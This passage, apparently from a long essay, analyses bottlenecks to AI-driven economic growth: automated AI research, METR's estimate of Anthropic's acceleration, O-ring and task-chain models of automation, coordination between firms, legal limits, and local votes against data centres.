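The result reverses if research progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. On this assumption, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

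Neither figure is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. For the second estimate, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The data therefore don't settle the central question of whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a method that works in a small model reliably works in a model a thousand times larger, the computing power for one large experiment could instead run a thousand useful small ones. But a fixed advantage of that kind does not remove the ceiling. To do that, virtual researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

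*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies three possible limits besides experiments: the computing power needed to run the virtual researchers, the computing power needed to train each new model, and the human work that AI cannot yet do. The last of these may shrink on its own. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology makes AI researchers cheaper to run and also reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do, so a low σ between tasks matters less over time. That model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it cannot be used to determine whether chips would run short.

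### How many researchers can work at once?

Even with unlimited chips, some work has to happen in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. AI research has the same problem, since each step of a training run depends on the one before. If testing an idea takes a month and each idea builds on the last result, a laboratory can take only twelve steps a year, however many researchers it employs.

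Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and fit the pieces together. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for the methods and tools that help them do this. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example, and a good simulator of the factory would be another. In his model, the scarcer input, researchers or parallelization technology, limits research effort.

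Progress then depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps pace with the number of virtual researchers, it does not slow them down. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress explodes later than the standard models predict. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise further. Trammell expects a large initial jump, because copies of an AI system can share everything they know without years of training. Nobody has measured how far the limit would move after that. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

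Copies of one AI system may also think too much alike, which would make a larger research force less useful. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Oettl cites supporting evidence from Hao and colleagues' study of 41 million scientific papers. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers, but the range of topics narrowed by 4.6% and follow-on engagement between researchers fell by 22%. Scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive anyway, so the tools may not account for all of the threefold difference.

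### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have seen

By late 2026, these arguments could be tested at the leading AI companies. Staff from METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark index behind this conclusion has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

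*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

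Even a doubling of the pace of AI progress suggests strong bottlenecks, because researchers may have to work about ten times as fast to achieve it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers are working. (Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment.) Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If the growth of training power has not changed, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because the easiest improvements have already been made.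 Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

The calculation also offers a rough check on σ. At σ = 0.5, with equal shares and no additional computing power for experiments, infinitely fast researchers could at most double the rate at which algorithms improve. If that rate has really risen 2.5-fold, either σ is higher than 0.5 or Anthropic has been running more experiments. (If the overall speed-up was only 1.3, which METR says would not surprise it, σ could still be 0.5.)

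Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for more experiments. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, because otherwise their ideas would queue for testing. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

By this formula, tripling the rate of progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour if computing power stays fixed, but only three times as much if both grow together. Counting the added computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, but training is a different use of the chips. Tadepalli bases his argument on what Anthropic had reason to do, and the company has not published the figures that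 would confirm it. If he is right, the speed-up depends partly on the supply of chips, which cannot be tripled on demand.

Bottlenecks also exist within a single researcher's work. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if the tasks other than coding are a strict bottleneck, there is a limit to how much faster coding can raise output. Someone who used to spend half the day writing code could at most double their output if coding took no time.

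This may be part of what happened at Google DeepMind. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the work. Decrypt reported at the time that AI already wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's finding may already be out of date. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The two companies also measure progress differently, which may explain some of the contrast.

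### Are ideas the scarce input?

Ideas are getting harder to find, and a faster search has to more than make up for that. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose estimates the first section used, studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, summarises their result: keeping up that pace takes 18 times as much research as in 1971. The data end in 2014, so research input had to grow by about 7% a year to keep progress steady.

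If AI made chip research 2.25 times as productive, one of Benjamin Jones's multiples, it would supply what the industry used to add in about 12 years. His tenfold multiple would supply about 34 years' worth. Either would help greatly, but the gains would eventually run out unless AI kept improving.

Teresa Fort and colleagues dispute that research has become less productive. According to EIG, they compared research spending, patents and growth at American firms outside farming over more than four decades. They found that firms now get at least as many patents for each dollar of research as they used to, and that a firm with new ideas still grows about as much as before. But a trend common to all firms has worsened, lowering their growth whether or not they invent anything. If so, AI could produce many more ideas without reversing that trend.

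The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Bloom and colleagues measure technical results, such as transistors per chip, while a patent may cover a large advance or a trivial one. Firms can also grow by taking customers from one another. If every firm invents more but the inventions mostly win sales from rivals, each invention still helps the firm that made it, but the average firm does not gain, and the loss would appear as a downward trend across all firms. In that case, Fort and colleagues' results would be compatible with ideas contributing less to the economy as a whole.

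Fort and colleagues do not explain the trend. EIG suggests several possible causes, including slower growth in the supply of labour since the 1970s, large firms using political connections to keep out competitors, and methods spreading more slowly from the best firms to the rest. The last would matter most for AI, because a better supply of new ideas would do little for firms that have not yet adopted existing ones. Productivity has been growing faster at leading firms than at others, which suggests that many firms are in this position.

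## Interdependent steps inside jobs and firms

A firm that adopts a better method for one step usually has to change the steps around it too, which is one reason adoption is slow. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory where one operator ran a machine that dips circuit boards, soldered cables and inspected finished motors, one job after another. Once a robot took over the soldering, the operator could do the other two jobs while the robot worked, and this stage of production could handle 81% to 99% more motors. But the stage had taken only a tenth of the time needed to make a motor, so the estimated gain for the whole process was about 5%.

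The weak-links formulas can describe that result because they model how much of each task gets done. They leave out how well people or machines do it, which matters inside a job or a firm because one bad step can ruin the work that went into all the others.

### O-ring production

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch because a rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of its booster rockets. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around this kind of failure. Each step has a quality q between 0 and 1, which one can read as the chance that the step goes right. In O-ring production, the qualities of all the steps multiply:

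chance that the product works = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a product depends on ten steps that each go right 99% of the time, it works about 90% of the time. At 95%, it works only about 60% of the time. Similarly, an AI agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a hundred-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time, unless something catches its mistakes along the way.

O-ring production differs from weak links with σ below 1, where the problem is a shortage that more workers can fix. A builder with too few bricklayers to carry out all the plans can hire more, and until then the surplus plans go unused. Hiring more people does not help in O-ring production, because ten careless technicians cannot replace one careful one. Making any step 1% more reliable makes the whole product 1% more reliable, and that 1% is worth more when the other steps already go well, whereas with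 weak links, improving a task that is already plentiful adds almost nothing.

Kremer used the model to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together and why pay rises steeply with skill. Suppose ten workers are 99% reliable, ten are 95% reliable, and a firm needs two teams of ten. If each team attempts one product, two evenly mixed teams produce an average of 1.47 working products in total. Putting all the 99% reliable workers in one team raises the total to 1.50.

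There are more ways around a bad step in a firm than in a single job, and more still in the whole economy. Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell, in *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, a podcast episode on Kremer's paper, think O-ring logic is very strong within one person's work, fairly strong within a firm, and much weaker in the whole economy. They point out that there are now several ways to reach space, so a weak part in one rocket matters less than it did in the 1980s.

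### What workers do with the time they save

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models the output of a single job as the product of the quality of its tasks. The quality of each task depends on how much time the worker spends on it. A machine can take over a task at a fixed quality, and the worker then divides the whole day among the remaining tasks.

Suppose a consultant spends two hours a day on each of four tasks: research, analysis, slides and client meetings. Call the quality of each task 1, so that output is also 1. (Quality here is a score that can rise above 1, not a probability.) If machines take over k of the n tasks, each at quality θ, then

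output = θᵏ × (n/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The second part of the formula is the effect of the extra time. If a machine makes the slides as well as the consultant did, θ is 1 and the other three tasks each get a third more time, so output rises to (4/3)³, or 2.37. Output would rise even if the machine were much worse at slides, as long as θ was above 0.42.

Now suppose a unit of output sells for $100, and each machine is expensive, at $145 a day.

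| Tasks automated | Output | Value of output minus cost of machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | $100 |
| 1 | 2.37 | $92 |
| 2 | 4 | $110 |
| 3 | 4 | −$35 |

A firm that tried one machine would lose $8 a day and might conclude that automation is unprofitable, but two machines together would earn it $10 a day. The first machine adds $137 of output and the second adds $163, because the time the second frees goes to tasks that the consultant already does better than before. Firms may therefore adopt several machines at a time. If the machines improved gradually, the firm would automate nothing until they were about 99% as good as the consultant had been, and then it would automate two tasks at once.

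Pay can rise under partial automation for the same reason. With two machines, the firm has $110 left after paying for them, compared with $100 before. If employers compete for consultants, some or all of the extra $10 goes to the consultant, even though machines now do half the job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when a job's tasks depend on one another, the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the share of tasks AI can do, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

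The size of these gains depends on the assumption that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. That is a lot to expect of most work, since a consultant with twice as long for a client meeting will not make it twice as good. If quality rises only with the square root of time, two machines double output instead of quadrupling it, and the second adds less than the first, so there is no longer a reason to bundle them. There would be a reason again in a job with ten tasks, because the extra time would improve much more of the day's work.

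Higher output per worker does not guarantee more jobs either. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each learn to make ten calculators a day instead of one. If customers buy no more calculators when the price falls, the firm needs only one worker. Imas also argues that firms have the strongest reason to automate jobs with few tasks. If automating one more task costs $10 million, the investment is worth far more when that task is the last one that needs a person than when 19 others remain. On this view, long-distance lorry drivers should worry more than management consultants, although exposure indices rank consultants as more exposed.

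A reader of the essay replied that workers with many tasks could become more and more valuable until they suddenly stop being valuable. This happens in the consultant example if machines become almost free and keep improving, and the firm automates three tasks and leaves the consultant with client meetings. The firm would pay the consultant at most the difference between the value of its output with and without a person. If the price of output stays at $100, that is $300 a day when machines are as good as the consultant originally was, and $2,700 when they are three times as good. When they are four times as good, it is nothing, because machines then run the meetings as well as a consultant who spends the whole day on them. In reality, the price would fall long before output rose that much, but the example still shows that rising pay does not prove a job is safe.

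### Chains of steps and the cost of checking

Gans and Goldfarb assume that a machine's quality is known, so nobody has to check its work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies AI that sometimes fails and needs checking. Its example is a data scientist whose work has five steps: defining a business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings.

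The data scientist could hand the three middle steps to AI one at a time and check the result of each. AI could also do all three in a row, in which case the data scientist checks only the report. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps a chain. If the report is wrong, the AI starts again, so the data scientist can expect to spend

time for one check / (q₂ × q₃ × q₄)

where each q is the AI's chance of getting that step right. Checking is therefore a fixed cost of the chain. Adding another step makes a failure more likely but does not add another check.

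The paper works through a three-step example, which the table applies to the data scientist, with the times in minutes.

| Step | Doing it by hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the data | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Building the analysis | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Drafting the report | 8 | 4 | 90% |

A data scientist who considers each step separately would do the first two by hand and give only the report to AI, which takes 35.4 minutes in total. Having AI do all three in a chain takes 15.6 minutes, even though it fails at the analysis seven times out of ten. It is still better to leave the analysis to AI because doing it by hand would break the chain, and somebody would then have to find the data or spend 25 minutes checking it.

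This result depends partly on the assumption that a report takes four minutes to check no matter how much of the work behind it AI has done. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that a longer chain could take longer to check, and say that chains still make sense if the extra time is less than the added step would take on its own. In this example, the advantage over the original arrangement would disappear if the check took about nine minutes.

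The other assumption, that the data scientist notices every failure, is harder to accept. Three-quarters of the attempts in the example fail. If the data scientist missed one failed attempt in ten, 22% of the reports that passed the check would be wrong. Mistakes in how the AI chose the data may be especially hard to see in a finished report. Long chains are therefore safest where a check is quick and strict, as when a programmer runs a good set of tests. In work where mistakes surface months later, the lack of a good check could hold back automation even if the AI is usually right.

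### Why gains can arrive late

The order of the steps matters, as well as how many of them AI can do. In another of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, no chain is worthwhile, and people do everything by hand in 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, a chain saves almost 4 minutes. An exposure index would give both orderings the same score.

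A chain also becomes worthwhile only when AI is reliable enough. The paper shows this with a workflow that has one step that is easy for AI and one that is hard. As AI improves, its success rate rises on both steps but stays much lower on the hard one.

| AI's success rate on the easy step | Cheapest arrangement | Human time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% or less | A person does both steps | 14 |
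| 70% | AI does the easy step | 11.7 |
| 90% | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 95% | AI does both steps in a chain | 7.4 |
| 100% | AI does both steps in a chain | 4 |

Raising AI reliability from 50% to 90% saves less than 4 minutes of human time, while raising it from 90% to 100% saves more than 6. The chain becomes the arrangement that takes the least human time at about 92% reliability. Human time starts to fall much faster at that threshold, though it doesn't drop suddenly. One more percentage point of reliability saves about 3 seconds just below the threshold and about 80 seconds just above it. A firm that judged AI by its early gains would therefore badly underestimate the value of improvements past the threshold.

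### Do people already use AI in chains?

Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns in two datasets. The first is O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which lists about 18,000 tasks. They combined it with human ratings of which tasks AI could speed up and with records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which show the tasks people actually use AI for. The second is a catalogue of business processes, such as procurement and order management, with 13,482 steps in 525 groups.

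In O\*NET, the average run of consecutive steps that AI performs is 1.45 steps, which is very short but longer than in random reshufflings of the same tasks. In the business processes, the average is 1.16, also longer than chance would produce.

They then compared similar tasks in different occupations. AI is 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to perform a task if it performs the one immediately before or after. For comparison, it performs 13% of all tasks in the database. Whether AI performs a task two steps away makes no detectable difference once the comparison accounts for differences between occupations or kinds of task.

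The last test was whether AI does less where the steps it could do are more scattered. In the business processes, when scatter was one standard deviation higher, the share of steps that AI performed was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. There was no reliable effect in O\*NET.

A serious weakness is that O\*NET does not record the order in which people do their tasks, so Demirer and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to order them. The model may have placed similar tasks side by side, in which case people might use AI for neighbouring tasks simply because AI is good at that kind of task. Ten different prompts gave much the same results, and the method recovered a good part of the order in processes where the true sequence was known. The business processes avoid this problem because practitioners recorded the order, but the data on AI use in them is limited because it comes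 from the most similar O\*NET tasks. Demirer and colleagues describe all their results as associations, not causal effects. The evidence fits the idea that neighbouring steps matter but does not show that easier checking is the reason.

### The last part of a task

Firms may also automate only part of a single task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that partial automation is often the cheapest choice because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the one before. Suppose a firm pays $1,000 to cut an AI system's error rate from 40% to 20%, and each further halving costs four times as much as the last. If people handle the cases that the system gets wrong, the first halving spares them 20% of all cases, the second 10% and the third 5%. The cost for each percentage point of work saved rises from $50 to $400 and then $3,200, so at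 some point it is cheaper to keep paying people to handle the remaining cases.

Li and colleagues estimated these costs for using computer vision in 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting products. They used experiments to measure how accuracy improves as developers spend more on training, and a survey of 3,778 workers and experts to estimate how accurate a system has to be for each task. A single firm that develops its own system would save money by automating work that accounts for about 11% of the wages spent on these tasks. Most of that saving comes from partial automation.

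The result depends heavily on who pays for development. A halving that costs one firm $16,000 costs only $16 each when a thousand firms share it. Li and colleagues find that the share worth automating rises sharply when one supplier serves the whole economy, and that firms which adopt a shared system usually automate most of the task. Many firms now buy AI this way. Li and colleagues expect the same to hold for language models, but they tested only computer vision at current prices. Falling development costs would keep moving the point where further automation stops being worthwhile, so their claim that partial automation is often the long-run outcome needs more support.

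The cases left for people may also be the hardest. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating reviews within organisations, points out that a high success rate on routine cases does not show how much work the exceptions take. If AI handles 90% of insurance claims but the other 10% used to take half the staff's time, it saves only half of that time.

### Tacit knowledge and hand-overs

People also learn from doing a task, and some of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which they use without being able to write it down. In *Workflows and Automation* (2026), Trammell shows that this learning can make the first steps of automation nearly worthless. Suppose an analyst spends two hours cleaning data and three hours interpreting it. Cleaning the data teaches her what is odd about it, and without that knowledge, interpreting it would take her five hours. Automating the cleaning alone saves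 no time, so she keeps doing it by hand, but automating both tasks saves all five hours.

As in Demirer and colleagues' model, the benefit comes late and all at once, but for a different reason. Checking AI's work could also become harder over time if workers no longer gain the tacit knowledge that comes from doing it themselves. An analyst who has never cleaned a dataset may not notice when an AI has cleaned one badly.

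Dividing a job between people takes extra work, because whoever takes over has to find out what the last person did and why. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, giving three tasks to three specialists costs 9 units if hand-overs are free and 18.5 if they are not. Having one person do the first two tasks is then slightly cheaper, even though that person needs both skills and the firm pays for both all day. They use the same reasoning to explain why professors wipe their own boards. The university could hire someone cheaper, but finding and instructing that person mid-lecture would cost more than it saved.

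AI could make jobs broader, because it can reduce the skill a task needs and so make it easier for one person to cover several. It could also make jobs narrower, since tasks are easier to split between people when AI can write the hand-over notes. But some of the reasons for grouping tasks into one job have little to do with processing information. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* points out that organisations also allocate authority and settle conflicts. For example, AI can draft two departments' budget requests, but someone still has to decide which department gets the money.

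The American telephone company AT&T shows how long interdependent steps can delay a technology that works. Inventors developed mechanical call switching in the 1880s. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, report that AT&T began to replace its telephone operators only in the late 1910s and finished nearly a century after the invention. Operators had once made up more than half its workforce. As the largest firm in the country, AT&T could afford the machines, but Feigenbaum and Gross found that call switching was tied to nearly every other activity in the business, which had grown up around the operators. For example, customers could not place their own calls until they had telephones with dials.

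### Firms that reorganised around AI

If reorganising is the difficulty, firms that learn how to do it should gain more from the same AI. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested this in a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of them received access to leading AI models, usage credits and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of firms that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general business practice.

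The start-ups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower, and their demand for labour was no different. Both groups had the same tools, so the experiment is good evidence that knowing where to use AI can itself be a bottleneck.

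The 1.9-times revenue figure is weaker evidence of how large the gains would be elsewhere. The largest increases were among the top tenth of firms, so the figure does not describe a typical participant. The sums could also be small. The Digital Data Design Institute highlights one start-up that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. Young firms also have few old systems to replace and few employees whose jobs would have to change, so a set of good examples may remove most of the obstacle they face. AT&T, by contrast, already knew what it wanted to automate but still took decades to do it.

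### Delay and sudden release

Because the steps in a job or firm depend on each other, AI's contribution to growth may stay small for years, held back by the steps it cannot do. Or it may stay small only until AI is reliable enough for firms to hand over whole chains of steps at once. Both can be true of a single workflow, with small gains at first and larger ones once AI can handle the whole chain. The effect on the economy as a whole is much less certain.

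Firms will reach their thresholds at different times. A process with reliable checks may be ready for a long chain years before one in which mistakes are hard to see. Sudden changes at thousands of firms can add up to what looks like steady growth. Demirer and colleagues show that, under some strong assumptions, differences between firms give their model the same economy-wide production function as in the weak-links section, with σ below 1. This holds even though no single firm in the model can substitute one step for another. The model is consistent with any σ below 1, so it does not help to decide between 0.3 and 0.75.

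AI could still bring these changes closer together than earlier machines did, because a better model reaches every subscriber on the same day. Most firms would then have to reorganise before they saw much benefit, which takes time and can lower productivity at first. McElheran, Yang and Kroff (2026) found this initial drop, the early stage of a "productivity J-curve", among American manufacturers adopting industrial AI, though young firms fared better.

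These bottlenecks may therefore ease largely through new firms that never organised work the old way. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, find that start-ups built around AI have hierarchies about half a seniority level flatter than other start-ups. Their valuations are similar, but their value per employee is higher. Valuations reflect what investors hope for, so this does not yet show higher output. Growth through new firms also depends on how fast they can win customers, which is easier in software than in hospitals or electricity supply.

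So far, there is better evidence that interdependent steps delay the gains from a technology than that those gains are later released suddenly. AT&T is a documented case of interdependence holding back a working technology for decades, while the evidence for a sudden release is mostly models and one experiment with start-ups. However, the average chain of 1.45 steps is based on records of AI use from a study published in early 2025. Agents have since become much better at long jobs, so chains are probably longer now. A large rise in that average, in work where people can check the results well, would be an early sign that the release had begun. The release would still come later wherever a firm cannot change its own steps until its suppliers or customers change theirs.

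## Coordination between organisations, legal permission and public consent

A supermarket that let an AI system adjust its orders every hour would gain little if its suppliers still planned deliveries from a weekly email. This is a coordination bottleneck, because the gain is available only if several parties change together.

Suppose a retailer and a supplier are each thinking of spending $1 million on a new ordering system. Each would save $3 million if both had the system, and nothing if only one did.

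| | Supplier keeps the old system | Supplier switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Retailer keeps the old system** | Retailer $0, supplier $0 | Retailer $0, supplier −$1m |
| **Retailer switches** | Retailer −$1m, supplier $0 | Retailer +$2m, supplier +$2m |

Each firm loses by switching alone, so both may keep the old system for years even though they know the new one is better. The retailer would switch only if it thought the supplier's chance of switching was above one in three.

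Coordination gets harder with more partners. If the retailer's saving depends on ten suppliers, each 90% likely to switch, the chance that they all switch is 35%, which is barely enough for the retailer to switch too. With eleven suppliers, the chance falls to 31%, and the retailer keeps its old system.

A firm can sometimes solve this problem by covering its partner's costs. The retailer could pay the supplier's $1 million as well as its own and still be $1 million better off. This works less well when the partner is worried about something other than cost. In May 2025 Aurora, an American developer of self-driving lorries, put a person back in the driver's seat a few weeks after it had started driverless runs in Texas. Aurora said its system did not need one, but PACCAR, which built the lorries, had asked for it because the vehicles contained prototype parts.

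### Makers and users

Firms may also do too little when they fully expect their partners to act. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg showed this in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995) for the makers and users of a general-purpose technology. Better chips give a hearing-aid company more reason to design new hearing aids, and better hearing aids give the chip maker more reason to improve its chips. But each side pays the full cost of its own work and gets only part of the benefit.

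An example with invented numbers shows how the two shortfalls feed each other. An AI developer spends x million dollars on a model for hospitals, and the hospitals spend y million on changing how they work, so that

joint benefit = 40 × (x × y)^(1/4)

The best outcome overall is for each side to spend $100 million, which produces benefits of $400 million. But if each side receives half the benefits, the developer would spend only about $40 million even if the hospitals spent $100 million, because half the return on its spending would go to them. The hospitals hold back for the same reason, which makes the developer's work less valuable. The two sides end up spending $25 million each, and benefits fall to $200 million. Giving the developer a larger share would not fix this, because the hospitals would then have less reason to invest.

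Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe a similar problem between users. If a bank's complaints lead the developer to improve its model, every hospital that uses the model benefits, but no hospital pays the bank for that. A large, dependable buyer can help, as the American military did when it bought early semiconductors.

Their argument concerns incentives and includes no estimate of the investment shortfall. AI developers in 2026 do not seem reluctant to invest, since they are ordering memory chips and turbines faster than manufacturers can make them. If there is a shortfall, it is more likely among AI users.

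### Redesigning a system

Users can also spend money on AI and change very little. In *Power and Prediction* (2022), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish a point solution, which puts AI into one decision and leaves everything else unchanged, from a system solution, which redesigns the decisions that depend on one another. One of their examples is a restaurant that uses AI to forecast how many avocados it will need.

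Say that customers want 60, 100 or 140 kilograms of avocados a week, each equally often, and that the restaurant has always ordered 100.

| Kilograms eaten | Quiet week | Normal week | Busy week | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has a forecast | 60 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Only the restaurant uses the forecast | 60 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| The supplier and growers use it too | 60 | 100 | 140 | 100 |

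With its forecast, the restaurant stops throwing avocados away. But the supplier still buys 100 kilograms a week, so it now throws away 40 in quiet weeks and runs short in busy ones. The waste has moved up the chain, and customers eat exactly as much as before. (A supplier with many customers would have less trouble, because one restaurant's busy week is often another's quiet one. The problem is worst when everybody's demand rises at once, as in a heatwave.)

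Walmart carried out a redesign of this sort with older technology. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe how the company began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, which let central managers see each product's sales as they happened. By 1991 it also had a system that automatically generated each store's orders and shared live sales data with suppliers. Central managers took over decisions about what each store would stock. Walmart could do this partly because it was large enough for suppliers to adapt to it, whereas a single restaurant has no such influence over avocado growers.

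Most firms have not got far with redesign. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, and nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. Outside the 6% of respondents classed as high performers, only about a quarter reported redesigning workflows around AI instead of inserting it into existing ones. These are managers' own descriptions of their firms, and some firms that have not redesigned their workflows may have good reasons to wait.

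### Licences, liability and approval

Some changes also need the agreement of people outside the business. Legislatures, regulators and courts decide who may do certain work, which products firms may sell, and who pays when something goes wrong.

Occupational licences restrict work such as law and medicine to people with approved qualifications. In January 2023 the American company DoNotPay planned to use an earpiece to let its AI tell a defendant in traffic court what to say. Its chief executive called this off after state bar officials warned that he could face prosecution for practising law without a licence. The licence rules may have done some good here, since the Federal Trade Commission later found that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" was as good as a human one. AI has improved greatly since then, but these rules require a licensed person, so a better model does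 not satisfy them, though it can help a licensed lawyer serve more clients.

Liability slows AI down by making somebody pay for its mistakes. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the airline's chatbot had misinformed him about refunds. When the news site Ars Technica checked a few days later, the chatbot seemed to be gone from the airline's website. A payment of that size would deter few firms. If a chatbot saves $5 per enquiry and makes an $800 mistake once in a thousand, mistakes cost 80 cents per enquiry. But if an AI doctor saves $5 per consultation and makes a $1 million mistake once in 100,000, mistakes cost $10 per consultation, twice what it saves. So liability should hold AI back mainly where rare errors are very expensive. Firms also struggle to estimate that expense because, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig observed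 in 2025, governments have yet to write the liability and insurance rules for AI.

Regulators must approve some products before firms can use them in public. California had allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to run driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023 one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Within weeks the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what happened. General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024. Cruise's competitor Waymo kept its permits and has expanded to more cities. The suspension left San Francisco with fewer driverless taxis for a time but did not stop the technology from spreading.

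The law sometimes requires a person to be responsible for a decision. European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made by software alone. In April 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam ruled that Uber had violated the rights of several drivers when it closed their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

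Where the law requires a person to properly review each case, AI can prepare the case but not decide it, as with a judge's rulings. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one person can decide at most 48 cases in an eight-hour day. A firm can decide more cases by hiring more reviewers, so the rule limits each reviewer's output but not the firm's total. This limit matters more for millions of small decisions about insurance claims than for a surgeon's operations, which take hours anyway.

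These cases show that legal rules can stop particular uses of AI, but each involved a product that had gone wrong or that its maker had not tested properly. The cases also don't show how much the rules cost the whole economy, which nobody has measured well.

### The votes on data centres

Planning rules can restrict AI itself, because they determine where developers may build data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count reproduced in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected additional reviews of industrial projects.

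Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five towns there banned data centres outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). One of the five was Piqua, a city of 20,000 people where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre. Its voters also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, gave themselves the final say over any development costing more than $450 million on a former car factory site. A developer had proposed an $8 billion data centre for the site, according to the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

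The count of 40 defeats out of 41 somewhat exaggerates the legal effect, because several measures in Illinois and one in New Jersey were advisory. Residents had started more than half of the measures, so the votes took place largely where people already objected. But these towns do not seem unusual, since 76% of voters in a national exit poll that Stanciuc cites said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

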